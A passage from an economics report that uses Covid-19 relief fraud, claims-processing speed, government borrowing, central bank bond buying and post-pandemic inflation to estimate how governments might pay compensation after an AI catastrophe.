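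The Department of Labor, which oversees the programme, objected to the sampling and told GAO that the model "likely overestimates the level of fraud". Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023) reports that the department did not dispute that fraud was rampant at the start. The department had an interest in a low figure, but its objection has some merit, because clerical mistakes can also cause mismatches between databases.

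Two lower figures are available, and neither is a good substitute. States had identified only $5.3 billion of fraudulent payments by May 2023, but that excludes any fraud their overstretched offices failed to detect. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance*, an earlier report with the same main title, estimated over $60 billion by applying the lowest plausible fraud rate for the regular programme to all the pandemic payments. The new programme for the self-employed almost certainly had a higher fraud rate, because it at first relied on applicants' own word about their past work, whereas in the regular programme an employer can contradict a false claim.

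The largest fraud estimate concerns loans and grants to small businesses. The Small Business Administration (SBA) Office of Inspector General's *Report 23-09* (2023) found that the SBA had paid more than $200 billion to potentially fraudulent applicants, at least 17% of the money in its two main pandemic programmes. The inspector general's staff counted payments with warning signs, such as several applications from one internet address, and had not investigated each of them. The SBA objected that many such applications turn out to be legitimate on review, and put likely fraud at $36 billion. Because the SBA was defending its own record, it had a reason to prefer a low figure that the inspector general did not share. Fraud in these programmes therefore probably lies between the two figures, but nobody has shown where.

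Tom Hayhoe, the UK's government-appointed Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner, estimated in his final report that fraud and error cost £10.9 billion across the country's whole pandemic response. In *Covid fraud cost UK taxpayer £10.9 billion, reveals independent report* (2025), the UK government blames the previous government's ministers, from a rival party, for leaving "the front door open to fraud". About £5 billion of the loss came from furlough and other employment schemes, according to *Most of £11bn Covid fraud scheme beyond recovery, report finds*, a summary by the business group AGCC.

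Earlier British estimates were higher. In 2022 the Public Accounts Committee expected three departments to lose at least £15 billion, including £5.3 billion from the furlough scheme, or 8.7% of what it had paid out by then.

| | Estimated loss | Share of money paid (%) | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment benefit, fraud | $100–135 billion | 11–15 | $1.2 billion |
| US small-business programmes, potential fraud | over $200 billion | at least 17 | nearly $30 billion |
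| UK, all schemes, fraud and error | £10.9 billion | 3 | £1.8 billion |

The British share is far lower than the American ones mainly because it covers all spending, including vaccines and hospital care, which were harder to defraud than cash schemes. The furlough figure of 8.7% is a fairer comparison with American unemployment benefit, and it is not much below GAO's lower estimate. For the United States, the GAO and inspector general estimates in the table add up to between $300 billion and $335 billion, around 7% of the $4.51 trillion that agencies paid. With the SBA's figure instead of the inspector general's, the share falls to between 3% and 4%. Other programmes also had fraud, so the true share could be higher. On the 7% estimate, recipients with a genuine claim received about 20% of GDP instead of 22%.

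Governments have recovered little of the money lost to fraud. American states had recovered about 1% of the estimated unemployment fraud by May 2023. The British government has recovered about 17% of its losses. *Covid corruption commissioner calls for fraud prevention reform* (Markson, 2025) reports Hayhoe's view that much of the rest is beyond recovery. American prosecutors had charged at least 3,205 defendants by March 2025, a large effort for a justice system, though small relative to the scale of the fraud.

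Recovery worked better where the government knew the recipient and still had some leverage over them. A federal health agency identified $2.6 billion that hospitals and other providers owed it, and had collected nearly half by September 2023. The SBA checked business loans for fraud before forgiving them, and refused to forgive more than $6.4 billion. It ran the same checks before paying out in two later programmes and stopped another $4.8 billion in payments.

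### Was the fraud a price worth paying?

In its submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the independent public inquiry into the country's handling of the pandemic, HM Treasury (2025) argues that paying quickly was worth the risk of fraud and waste. It writes that it knew about this risk and weighed it against the mass unemployment that a late response would have caused, and it credits its schemes with preventing the loss of millions of jobs. The Inquiry heard evidence on the economic response from 24 November to 18 December 2025 but has not yet published its findings on it. Its sixth report, the *Care Sector (Module 6) Report* (2026), came out in October 2026, and the remaining ones will follow until 2027.

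The Treasury has a strong case for paying quickly, since a well-checked loan in September can't help a firm that went bankrupt in May, but a weaker case for giving up the particular checks it did. The American cheques arrived faster than almost any other support and, as far as auditors could tell, little of the money went to the wrong people, because the IRS had the records before the emergency. Fraud was worst where officials had no records and accepted the applicant's word. A government that had promised in advance to cover AI losses would have time to prepare such records, as no government did in March 2020.

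Speed also caused waste without any fraud. In May 2021, the Public Accounts Committee heard that 10,000 shipping containers of protective equipment, which the government had ordered earlier in the pandemic, had yet to be unpacked. By contrast, the Treasury cited vaccines as a case where the government knowingly paid more for faster delivery.

### Flat payments and assessed claims

None of these schemes had to decide claims the way a court does. To win damages, a claimant must normally prove that the defendant caused the harm and how much it cost. The IRS required proof of neither. Unemployment offices asked whether someone had lost a job and what it had paid, but not who was to blame.

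The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund gives an idea of how long individual assessment takes. Congress created it in September 2001 for people injured in the terrorist attacks and the families of those who died. Its staff assessed each person's losses individually. By the time the fund finished in mid-2004, 33 months later, it had made about 5,560 awards worth roughly $7 billion, an average of almost $1.3 million. Running it cost a little under $90 million, or about $16,000 per award.

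That is around 170 awards a month. For comparison, the IRS sent out $273.5 billion in the 126 days between the signing of the CARES Act and the end of July 2020. That averages 1.8 million payments of $1,200 a day, counting the two weeks before the first payment. Suppose an AI catastrophe leaves one million people with a claim.

| | One million flat payments | One million assessed awards |
|---|---|---|
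| Average payment | $1,200 | $1.3 million |
| Total paid | $1.2 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| Time at the historical pace | less than a day | about 490 years |

A government would expand the fund. To handle a million claims in the same 33 months, it would need about 180 times as many assessors, lawyers and accountants. If the cost per award stayed the same, administration would cost $16 billion, a little over 1% of the compensation. The government could afford this, but it might struggle to find and train the staff, particularly if the catastrophe had also disrupted the courts, offices and computer systems they would need.

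The assessed awards would total about 6% of America's 2020 GDP. Federal agencies paid out that much in roughly the first three months of the pandemic. Spread over 33 months, the awards would equal about 2% of GDP a year. At this scale, the speed of assessment would limit payments long before the Treasury's ability to raise the money did. Slow assessment would make it easier for the government to borrow the money, but victims would wait longer to receive it.

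The September 11th fund also had a simpler task than an AI indemnity might. Its claimants had to show that they or their relatives had been at one of a few places on one day, and nobody disputed what had happened there. If an attacker used an AI system to shut down an electricity grid, a hospital patient's family would have to show that the patient died because the power failed, and a shop would have to show how much it would have sold. Claimants might also have to show that the AI system had contributed to the attack, unless the law creating the indemnity settled this for everyone.

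Unemployment benefit lies between the two columns. The states had to examine each claim, but they could apply a formula to a wage record, and by the end of July 2020 they had paid out nearly $300 billion. An indemnity could work similarly, with a fixed sum for a death and a share of recorded earnings for an injury. This would be much quicker than assessing every loss separately, but some families would receive less than a court would award. A formula also depends on reliable records. The states could not look up the earnings of the self-employed, which led to both delay and fraud.

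The government could also send everyone affected a flat advance within weeks and deduct it from a final award later. Genuine victims would have a reason to return for the assessment because they would still be waiting for the larger sum, but people with false claims would not, and the government would have to pursue them for the advance. The pandemic recovery rates suggest that it would get little of that money back, so it would do better to keep the advance small.

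## Who lent governments the money?

The American government borrowed $2.753 trillion between April and June 2020, about 13% of a year's GDP, and ended the quarter with $1.722 trillion in cash, according to a US Treasury (2020) statement. Its agencies had paid out only $1.3 trillion in relief by the end of June. In May, the government had planned to borrow $2.999 trillion that quarter, five times the previous quarterly record, set during the 2008 financial crisis (KFGO (2020), an American news station). A shortage of cash therefore did not cause the delays in American relief.

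### From short-term bills to longer bonds

A government borrows by selling securities, which entitle the holder to fixed payments on fixed dates. In the United States, securities that fall due within a year are called bills, and longer ones are notes or bonds. The Treasury announces how much it wants to raise, investors name the interest rate they would accept, and the Treasury takes bids starting with the lowest until it has sold it all. Dealers, many of them large banks, buy at these auctions and resell to pension funds, money market funds, foreign central banks and other investors.

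Bills raised most of the early money. The US Treasury's *August 2020 Quarterly Refunding Presentation* puts net sales of bills from April to June at about $2.4 trillion, or 87% of the quarter's borrowing. Baker, Miller and Rankin, in *Government Bond Markets in Advanced Economies During the Pandemic*, an article for Australia's central bank, explain that governments used bills because nobody knew how much money they would need, and short-term debt is easy to adjust. Bills also attract more kinds of investor than bonds do, because their price changes little when interest rates move.

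The drawback is that a bill sold in April may fall due in July, when the Treasury has to sell another at whatever rate investors then demand. The Treasury therefore began to replace bills with longer debt. It introduced a 20-year bond in May, and in August it announced larger auctions of every ordinary note and bond (Smith, 2020, *Quarterly Refunding Statement of Deputy Assistant Secretary for Federal Finance Brian Smith*). The monthly sale of seven-year notes, for example, was to grow from $44 billion in July to $53 billion in October.

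Some of the money that investors lent had come from the government. Households and businesses put much of their relief money in banks and money market funds, which used it to buy government debt. A family that saved its $1,200 cheque was in effect lending the money back to the Treasury. Foreign investors also increased their holdings of several countries' government debt.

The central bank bought government bonds from investors who already held them, rather than at the auctions. It paid with newly created reserves, which are the deposits that commercial banks keep at the central bank. This is called quantitative easing. An investor who sold an old bond to the central bank had cash to spend on a new one.

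### The market breakdown of March 2020

Before this large-scale borrowing could start, the Federal Reserve had to rescue the market in which the Treasury borrows. Investors normally buy US government debt in a crisis because they consider it safe, and at first they did. The yield on the ten-year note (the buyer's annual return, which falls as the price rises) dropped from 1.92% at the end of 2019 to a record low of 0.55% on 9 March. By 18 March it had risen to 1.20%, even though share prices were still falling.

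*The Federal Reserve's Market Functioning Purchases* (Fleming, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes who had been selling Treasuries and why dealers could not absorb the sales. Savers were withdrawing money from mutual funds, which sold Treasuries to pay them because Treasuries were the easiest assets to sell. Foreigners, including central banks that needed dollars, sold $498 billion of Treasury notes and bonds in March and April, compared with an average of $6 billion a month over the previous year. Hedge funds had borrowed heavily to profit from tiny price gaps between Treasuries and futures contracts, and had to sell when those gaps moved against them. Dealers usually buy the securities and hold them until another buyer appears, but they already held a lot and could not take on much more.

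The Federal Reserve promised on 15 March to buy at least $500 billion of Treasuries, and on 23 March to buy whatever amount the market needed. At the peak it bought $75 billion of Treasuries and $41 billion of mortgage securities a day, according to *Open Market Operations During 2020* (Getz, Remache and colleagues, 2021). From 13 March to 31 July it bought $1.77 trillion of Treasuries and $892 billion of mortgage securities, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog. As trading recovered, the Fed cut its combined purchases from an average of $104 billion a day in late March to $9.5 billion in late May.

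*The Treasury market in spring 2020* (2021), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, finds that neither fear of default nor fear of inflation explains the jump in yields. It also finds that the first announcement did little by itself, because sellers needed cash at once and the announcement only promised future purchases. Yields fell after the Federal Reserve increased its buying on 19 March. The Treasury's credit was good throughout, but for about two weeks it would have had difficulty selling long-term debt on normal terms.

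The market for British government bonds, known as gilts, failed on 19 March after an auction. William Allen's *Monetary Policy and Government Debt Management During the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2021) recounts that the office in charge of selling gilts feared it could not sell enough of them without extraordinary support. The Bank of England held an emergency meeting the same day and decided to buy £200 billion of bonds, almost all of them gilts. It added £100 billion in June (Bank of England, *Asset Purchase Facility*, 2020) and £150 billion in November.

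| Decision | Central bank | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2020 | Federal Reserve | at least $500 billion of Treasuries and $200 billion of mortgage securities |
| 19 March 2020 | Bank of England | £200 billion, mostly gilts |
| 23 March 2020 | Federal Reserve | no fixed limit |
| 10 June 2020 | Federal Reserve | at least about $80 billion of Treasuries and $40 billion of mortgage securities a month |
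| 17 June 2020 | Bank of England | another £100 billion of gilts |
| 5 November 2020 | Bank of England | another £150 billion of gilts |

The Bank of England finished buying UK government bonds in December 2021, when it held £875 billion of them. The Federal Reserve phased out its purchases by March 2022. The European Central Bank's pandemic purchase programme, which had a limit of €1.85 trillion, ended that month (*After inflation, a bond supply shock may be next for markets* (2021), an article on Investing.com).

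### Borrowing and central bank purchases compared

The deficits below are estimates for 2020 and projections for 2021 by Lizarazo, Piazza and colleagues (2021) in the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor*. The other columns show central bank purchases as a share of the net increase in government debt.

| | Deficit in 2020 (% of GDP) | Deficit in 2021 (% of GDP) | Central bank purchases, 2020 (% of new debt) | Central bank purchases, 2021 (% of new debt) |
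|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.9 | 10.8 | 55 | about 39 (% of deficit) |
| United Kingdom | 12.5 | 11.9 | 81 | about 92 |
| Japan | 10.3 | 9.0 | 53 | no comparable figure |
| Euro area | 7.2 | 7.7 | 95.5 | 95 (February 2020 to July 2021) |

The 2020 shares for the United States, Japan and the euro area come from the Flossbach von Storch Research Institute (2021), which belongs to a German asset manager. The British share is based on OMFIF's *The Bank of England nearly financed the deficit* (2021), which compares £290 billion of purchases with about £360 billion of net gilt sales. In 2021 the Bank bought almost £170 billion and private investors bought £14 billion. The longer euro area figure is from ING's *Bank Pulse* (2021).

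The American figure for 2021, 39%, is the roughest. It was calculated by dividing an assumed twelve months of purchases at $80 billion a month by the deficit, with GDP taken as about $23 trillion. The Federal Reserve bought slightly less because it slowed its purchases late in the year. But the Treasury also covered part of the deficit from its cash balance, so new debt was smaller than the deficit, and the Federal Reserve's share of it was probably higher than this figure.

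In all four economies, central banks bought government debt equal to more than half of what governments added in 2020. In the euro area, other investors together added almost nothing to their holdings. The United States depended less on its central bank, and investors other than the Federal Reserve took on about 45% of the new debt, an amount worth at least 6% of GDP in one year. This is the best evidence in the table that a rich country can quickly borrow a lot from the public, although the Federal Reserve was supporting the market at the time.

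### Did central banks pay for the deficits?

The two amounts can match without one having caused the other. Governments sold their debt to private bidders, and Baker and colleagues find that the ratio of bids to debt on offer stayed broadly within its historical range in the countries they studied. We also can't tell from the shares what would have happened without the central banks. Investors might have bought all the debt at a slightly higher interest rate, or they might have refused much of it at any rate the government could accept.

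Quantitative easing does not remove the need for a lender either. If a pension fund sells a $100 ten-year bond to the Federal Reserve, the fund then has $100 in its bank account, and its bank has $100 more in reserves. The government and the Federal Reserve together still owe the private sector $100, but they now owe it to a bank at a short-term interest rate that can change at any time. Quantitative easing therefore made the later cost of the debt more sensitive to interest rates.

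BIS's *Central bank asset purchases in response to the Covid-19 crisis* (2023) gives central banks' own reasons for buying assets, based on reports from 18 countries and the euro area. They bought at first to get markets working again. Central banks in rich countries kept buying to lower long-term interest rates, since they had already cut short-term rates about as far as they could. They wanted to support jobs and bring inflation up to target. The purchases also made government borrowing cheaper, but that was not their stated purpose.

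Allen doubts that the need to repair markets can explain purchases on this scale. American dealers' holdings had returned to normal by 15 April 2020, but the Federal Reserve had bought over $750 billion more by 11 December. In early 2021 the Bank of England was still buying gilts at an annual rate of 11% of GDP. Allen calculates that between March and November the Federal Reserve covered about half of its government's financing needs and the Bank of England covered nearly all of its government's. Neither government had sold much long-term debt to the market, on net. He concludes that there was little evidence for the popular belief that governments could borrow large sums cheaply for long periods, because investors had mostly lent to them for short periods.

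The Federal Reserve's timetable gives this criticism some support. According to Getz and colleagues, markets had stabilised by June, but the Fed did not add looser financial conditions to its stated aims until September. For three months it bought $80 billion of Treasuries a month mainly to preserve a recovery that had already happened. But the Eurosystem bought nearly all of a fairly small amount of new debt, while the Fed bought about half of a much larger amount. If central banks had bought debt just to fund their governments, the country with the largest deficit would probably have received the most help.

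How much a government could pay after an AI catastrophe depends less on why central banks bought bonds in 2020 than on whether they would do it again. In 2020, the purchases helped governments borrow cheaply and also served the central banks' own targets, so nobody had to choose between the two. Allen warned in early 2021 that these aims could soon conflict. During the Second World War, the American and British central banks also held down the yields on government debt, but they had to stop when inflation surged after the war. Allen also pointed out that the British government can legally overrule the Bank of England or change its inflation target, which would allow the purchases to continue but risk higher prices.

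### Conditions that made borrowing easy

Interest rates were already low when the pandemic began, after falling for four decades. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate by 1.5 percentage points in March 2020, to between zero and 0.25%, and short-term government yields fell to around zero in many rich countries. Inflation was below target in most of those countries and did not surge until later, so central banks could create money without breaking their mandates.

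Private saving also rose sharply. Lockdowns left people with less to spend money on, relief payments kept up their incomes, and businesses put off investment. After the panic of March, much of the money saved went into government debt. Baker and colleagues find that yields fell to record lows even though US and British government debt grew by about a third, and that of Australia, Canada and New Zealand by more than half.

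An AI catastrophe might not produce the same savings. If an attack destroyed power stations or factories, their owners would want to borrow for repairs while the government was borrowing for compensation. Damage to communications or payment systems could also stop the market from working. The New York Fed made its record purchases in 2020 with most of its staff at home, which would have been impossible without reliable networks. The US Treasury has some protection against this because it has kept a large cash balance since 2015 in case it temporarily cannot borrow. With the cash it held in June 2020, it could have paid out 8% of GDP without selling new debt, though it would also have had to repay Treasury bills as they fell due.

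### States that could not borrow as easily

Governments outside the rich countries had much less room to borrow. The rise in the deficit is a rough measure of average support, although it also includes lost tax revenue. All figures are shares of GDP, and those for country groups are averages.

| | Debt in 2019 (%) | Deficit in 2019 (%) | Deficit in 2020 (%) | Rise in deficit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
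| Advanced economies | 103.8 | 3.0 | 10.8 | 7.8 |
| Emerging markets | 54.7 | 4.7 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| Low-income countries | 44.2 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| Kenya | 59.0 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 0.8 |

Even these figures overstate the help that poorer states gave. The IMF (2021) attributes most of the rise outside the advanced economies to falling revenue. Total spending hardly changed in low-income countries. Governments there paid for the emergency largely by diverting money from other uses, and 60% of them cut investment below pre-pandemic projections.

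One reason is that frightened investors move money out of poorer countries and into rich ones they think are safer, as they did in early 2020. Many emerging-market central banks then bought government bonds for the first time, but most did so only to calm the market. Creating money on the American scale would have risked driving more investors away and weakening these countries' currencies further.

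A weaker currency is especially dangerous for a government that has borrowed in dollars. If the currency loses a fifth of its value against the dollar, the debt grows by 25% in local currency, which is what the government collects in taxes. The country's central bank cannot create dollars to repay the debt.

Taxes are also low in poorer countries. The IMF expected government revenue in low-income countries, including foreign aid, to settle at about 14.5% of GDP. Many people work informally and pay no income tax, which limits what the state can collect. Nakata, drawing on the OECD, notes that tax cuts therefore cannot reach these workers.

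Kenya faced a combination of these limits. Relative to GDP, its debt in 2019 was a little over half as large as America's, but debt payments took more than 20% of its tax revenue, and much of the debt was in foreign currencies. Its deficit rose by 0.8% of GDP in 2020, compared with 9.2% in the United States. A low debt ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much a government could pay if lenders doubt that it can collect enough tax to repay them. Brazil, also an emerging economy, was less constrained. It owes most of its debt in its own currency, and it let its deficit rise from 5.9% to 13.4% of GDP.

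Zambia, Chad and Ethiopia asked their creditors for debt relief. The IMF provided $117 billion of loans and debt service relief to 85 countries, about 4% of what the US Treasury borrowed between April and June 2020. After an AI catastrophe, a country in Kenya's position could borrow little to compensate its citizens. Most of the money would have to come from international lenders, or from the developer's home country if that country's indemnity covered victims abroad.

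## How much inflation did the spending cause?

Investors and central banks supplied the money for relief spending in 2020, and prices rose sharply over the next two to three years. The pandemic can help show how large a payout could be before it caused more inflation than a government would accept, but only if researchers can separate the effect of relief spending from the other causes of inflation.

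The peaks below come from official consumer price statistics, and the averages come from *Fiscal Influences on Inflation in OECD Countries, 2020-2023* (Barro and Bianchi, 2023).

| | Peak annual inflation (%) | Average, 2010–19 (%) | Average, 2020–23 (%) | Rise in average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1 (June 2022) | 1.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| United Kingdom | 11.1 (October 2022) | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
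| Euro area | 10.6 (October 2022) | 1.3 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Japan | 4.3 (January 2023) | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Economists disagree mainly about how much each of four causes contributed to inflation. Relief payments led households to demand more than businesses could supply. Factories and ports, still recovering from lockdowns, ran short of goods and parts. Energy became more expensive after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Central banks reacted slowly. Cochrane (2026), in *Inflation*, recounts that the Federal Reserve did nothing for a year while inflation climbed. A popular fifth explanation, that companies exploited the crisis to widen their profit margins, has less support. Lorenzoni (2025), in *What Caused U.S. Postpandemic Inflation?*, cites research showing that mark-ups over costs stayed fairly constant in Germany, Italy and the United States.

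US inflation had already risen sharply in 2021, before the war in Ukraine began, so the war cannot have caused the first American price rises. Elsewhere, much more of the inflation came later. Across the 21 economies that Barro and Bianchi compare, average inflation was 3.1% in 2021 and 8.1% in 2022. Countries that border Ukraine or Russia had about 2.5 percentage points more inflation a year than their spending would predict.

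Sumner (2026), in *Fiscal shocks, inflation and the Lucas Critique*, suggests that the inflation may have required both a large stimulus and a central bank that did nothing to offset it. Any estimate of the stimulus's effect therefore depends on what the Federal Reserve was doing at the time.

### Comparisons between countries

The simplest method is to compare the United States with countries that spent less. *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?* (Liu, Rivera-Reyes and two colleagues, 2022), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares it with nine countries, including Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom. In 2021, core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, rose from below 2% to above 4% in the United States, but only from about 1% to 2.5% on average in the other nine.

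They measured support by disposable income, the money people have after taxes and benefits. They estimated how inflation responds to this income, then calculated that if American support had been as moderate as in the less generous countries, annual inflation would have been about 3 percentage points lower by the end of 2021.

This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only a few quarters of pandemic data. Liu and Rivera-Reyes place it in the upper range of comparable research. They think the economy might have fallen into deflation without the support, so some of the 3 points may have offset a fall in prices.

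In *Fiscal policy and excess inflation during Covid-19*, de Soyres, Santacreu and Young (2022) looked at more countries and allowed for trade between them. They measured each country's excess inflation by subtracting its average inflation in 2015–2019 from its inflation in the year to the end of 2021, then related this excess to the country's own stimulus and that of its trading partners. Domestic stimulus was associated with 2.5 percentage points of excess inflation in the United States and 1.8 in the euro area. Generous support increased purchases of goods but had no noticeable effect on industrial production, which fits the idea that demand grew faster than supply.

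They also found that American stimulus added about 0.5 percentage points to inflation in the United Kingdom. The effect of Britain's own spending would come on top of that. If American spending raised prices in other countries too, comparing the United States with those countries understates the spending's effect. After a worldwide AI catastrophe, governments that paid compensation at the same time would push up one another's prices.

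This method's main weakness is that the countries the pandemic hit hardest may have both spent more and recovered more strongly. The recovery would then account for some of the inflation counted as the effect of stimulus. De Soyres and colleagues expect this to make their figures too high, and describe them as illustrative.

### The Georgia election

*Do Deficits Cause Inflation?* (Hazell and Hobler, 2024) studies three days in January 2021 instead of comparing countries. On 5 January, Georgia held runoff elections for two US Senate seats. If Democrats won both, they could pass a relief law without Republican votes. Hazell and Hobler collected reports from 20 investment banks and other research groups to measure investors' expectations. The median forecast was $900 billion of new stimulus if Democrats won both seats and none if they lost either. Because the banks thought the race was about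 even, the Democratic victory raised expected deficits by half that amount, or 2.1% of GDP.

Inflation swaps give a measure of the market's reaction. In these contracts, one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays actual inflation, so the fixed rate shows roughly what traders expect inflation to be. By the end of 7 January, traders expected prices in two years to be 0.39% higher than they would have expected without the election result. Dividing 0.39% by the extra deficits, 2.1% of GDP, gives an inflation multiplier of 0.19, which means that extra deficits worth 1% of GDP raise the price level by 0.19% over two years.

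The relief laws of December 2020 and March 2021 came to 13% of GDP, so this multiplier implies that they raised prices by 2.5%. American prices rose about 7.5% more than normal over 2021 and 2022, so the two laws would account for about a third of the excess. The same multiplier implies that the CARES Act raised prices by almost another 2%, although Hazell and Hobler warn that the multiplier may have been different in 2020.

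A later oil shock or parts shortage cannot have affected swap prices in early January, which is a great advantage of this design. But the estimate depends on one event, and rioters stormed the Capitol on the afternoon of the second day, 6 January. If the measurement stops just before the riot, the expected rise in prices is only 0.19% and the multiplier falls to 0.09. Hazell and Hobler prefer the longer period because swap traders usually take two or three days to absorb news.

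As a check, the paper compares swap prices from November to January with daily betting odds on the election. This gives a multiplier of about 0.35, though the size of the stimulus investors expected may also have changed over those weeks. The size of the January shock is also uncertain, because no bank put a number on the odds and most used phrases such as "toss-up".

Traders' forecasts also differ from actual inflation. Hazell and Hobler show that inflation forecasts tend to respond too little to news, especially in the years after 2019, so they regard 0.19 as a probable lower bound. The two-year limit also leaves out some of the effect. Traders expected the election result to raise prices by 0.77% over ten years, twice as much as over two years.

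### Shortages that demand created

Lorenzoni starts from a model by Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, and the economist Olivier Blanchard. They attributed most of the inflation to energy prices and disrupted supply chains. Their model has one equation each for wages, prices, short-term inflation expectations and long-term expectations. They take shortages as given and measure them by how often people search for the word on Google.

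Lorenzoni adds a fifth equation, in which shortages depend on earlier shortages and on the government's budget balance. A shop can run out of bicycles because a factory closed or because thousands of people spent their relief cheques on them, and the original model treats both as a supply problem. In the extended model, energy is still the largest cause of inflation, but deficits account for most of the inflation that Bernanke and Blanchard attributed to shortages. If the budget balance had stayed at its pre-pandemic average, total inflation between early 2020 and early 2025 would have been 2.4 percentage points lower.

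The pandemic closed factories and led governments to borrow, so shortages and deficits could have risen together without one causing the other. Lorenzoni includes past deficits to reduce this problem but acknowledges that it remains. The model also has no central bank, so the result applies only to the interest rates the Federal Reserve actually set.

These figures are similar, but they cover different periods. De Soyres and colleagues' 2.5 points are an addition to a single year's inflation, Hazell and Hobler's 2.5% is a rise in prices over two years, and Lorenzoni's 2.4 points are a total over about five years.

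### Inflation as a way of paying

Barro and Bianchi ask how governments paid for the extra spending, and find that most of the money came from inflation. Their starting point is the fiscal theory of the price level, which treats government debt somewhat like a company's shares. Investors value shares by the profits they expect, and government debt by the budget surpluses they expect. In its simplest form, the government's budget constraint is:

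B ÷ P = Σ (Tᵢ − Gᵢ) ÷ (1 + r)ⁱ

B is the market value of the debt in dollars and P is the price level, so the left side is the debt's real value. T is tax revenue and G is spending other than interest, both adjusted for inflation. The sum covers this year and all future years, and the real interest rate r reduces the weight of later years.

Suppose a government owes $100 and people expect future surpluses worth $100 at today's prices. It then borrows another $10 for relief, and nobody expects it to raise taxes or cut spending later. It now owes $110, but people still expect surpluses worth only $100 at today's prices. They try to exchange their bonds and money for goods, which pushes prices up by 10%. The $110 is then worth what $100 was worth before. If people instead expect $10 of extra taxes, the theory predicts no inflation.

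Cochrane, the theory's best-known advocate, uses this to explain why large deficits after the 2008 financial crisis did not raise inflation. He argues that people expected the government to repay that debt, as it usually had after recessions, but doubted in 2021 that it would repay all of the new debt.

Inflation can also reduce the debt gradually. One extra point of inflation each year takes about 1% off the real value of a payment due next year, but about 10% off one due in ten years. The effect therefore depends on the debt's *duration*, the average time until its payments fall due, weighted by their value. Barro and Bianchi derive an approximate rule:

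extra inflation per year ≈ η × extra spending ÷ (debt × duration)

Extra spending is the rise in government spending, excluding interest, in 2020 and 2021 compared with 2019, and η (eta) is the share of it that inflation pays for. In the United States, extra spending was 16.4% of GDP, debt was 108% of GDP, and the debt's duration was 5.3 years. If inflation paid for all the extra spending (η = 1), inflation would have to rise by 16.4 ÷ (1.08 × 5.3), or about 2.9 percentage points a year.

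| | Extra spending, 2020–21 (% of GDP) | Debt, 2019 (% of GDP) | Duration (years) | Extra inflation if it paid for everything (points a year) | Actual rise (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.4 | 108 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| United Kingdom | 18.0 | 86 | 12.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Euro area | 12.1 | 86 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Japan | 12.5 | 236 | 9.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Barro and Bianchi estimated η by comparing the last two columns across 20 countries and the euro area, adjusting for whether a country borders Ukraine or Russia. Their estimates were 0.76 for overall inflation and 0.82 for core inflation. Unexpected inflation therefore covered about 80% of the extra spending, leaving about 20% to be covered by higher taxes or later spending cuts. For periods ending between 2012 and 2019, the same method gives a share of about 8%.

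With just 21 observations, the margin of error for overall inflation runs from about 40% to slightly over 100%. The result also depends on dividing the extra spending by debt and duration, because extra spending alone has no statistically significant relationship with inflation. Barro and Bianchi also assume that the central bank cooperates and that the spending does not change real output.

Another problem is that the formula assumes higher inflation lasts about twice the debt's duration, which would be 25 years in Britain. At the end of 2023, British prices were about 10% higher than they would have been at the earlier inflation rate. If inflation then returned to its old rate, the extra inflation would have reduced the real value of the 2019 debt by at most 8% of GDP, less than half of the country's extra spending. Payments on more than a quarter of British debt also rise with prices,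 so inflation does not erode that debt. The same calculation for the United States gives 11% of GDP, or two-thirds of the extra spending. Inflation financed a lot of the response, but probably less than 80% of it.

In the euro area, a country's own spending made little difference to its inflation. Greece's extra spending was 22% of GDP and Ireland's was 4%, yet inflation averaged 3.3% a year in Greece and 4.0% in Ireland. A euro country that paid large compensation on its own would therefore share the resulting inflation with the rest of the euro area, and could not count on inflation to reduce its debt.

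### Who bears the cost

The cost fell mainly on whoever held government bonds or other assets with fixed payments when prices rose, such as pension funds, banks and savers. An investor whose American government bond came due at the end of 2023 might have received the full $100 owed. But prices were about 11% higher than they would have been at the old inflation rate, so the money bought only what $90 would otherwise have bought. In presentation slides on the same research, Barro and Bianchi call this "akin to partial debt default". People who owed money at fixed interest rates gained, because inflation also reduced the real value of their debts.

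Inflation can be a sensible way to pay for a rare emergency. Barro and Bianchi draw on an argument by the economists Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey that wartime inflation can work like insurance, with lenders accepting a loss in bad times so that the government can avoid a steep tax increase. But lenders have to believe such times will be rare. Cochrane points out that a government that routinely inflated away its debts would soon be unable to borrow.

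If a government indemnified AI developers, investors who expected it to pay claims through inflation could demand higher interest even before a catastrophe, especially on long-term bonds. Inflation would also reduce the real value of awards paid to victims in fixed yearly instalments, as it does for bond payments, unless the instalments rose with prices.

### If households simply spend the money

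In *Deficits and Inflation* (2026), Angeletos, Lian and Wolf object to how the standard modern version of the fiscal theory explains people's behaviour. It assumes that households plan over an infinite future. If they expect taxes to rise eventually to cover a deficit, they save their relief cheques to pay those taxes, and prices do not change. The deficit causes inflation only if they believe taxes will never rise enough. Nobody can test a belief about policy in the infinite future, and even a tax increase expected a century from now would remove the predicted inflation.

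In their own model, many households have little savings or plan only a few years ahead, so they spend much of a $1,200 cheque soon after it arrives, whatever taxes they expect decades later. This agrees with research on how people use government payments. Businesses respond to the extra demand partly by producing more and partly by raising prices.

The two theories nevertheless make similar predictions when neither taxes nor interest rates rise soon after the spending, as happened in 2021. If all the debt is short-term, they predict the same initial jump in prices, and their predictions match more closely the later taxes rise. Both also predict that a deficit of a given size will cause less inflation in a country with more debt. In the spending model, this is because a rise in prices destroys more of the public's wealth when the public owns more bonds, and people who feel poorer spend less.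 Barro and Bianchi's results therefore cannot show which theory is right.

If households spend their money quickly, the spending model predicts a short burst of inflation, whereas the fiscal theory predicts inflation that fades more slowly. The spending model also predicts less total inflation than the fiscal theory when the government has long-term debt.

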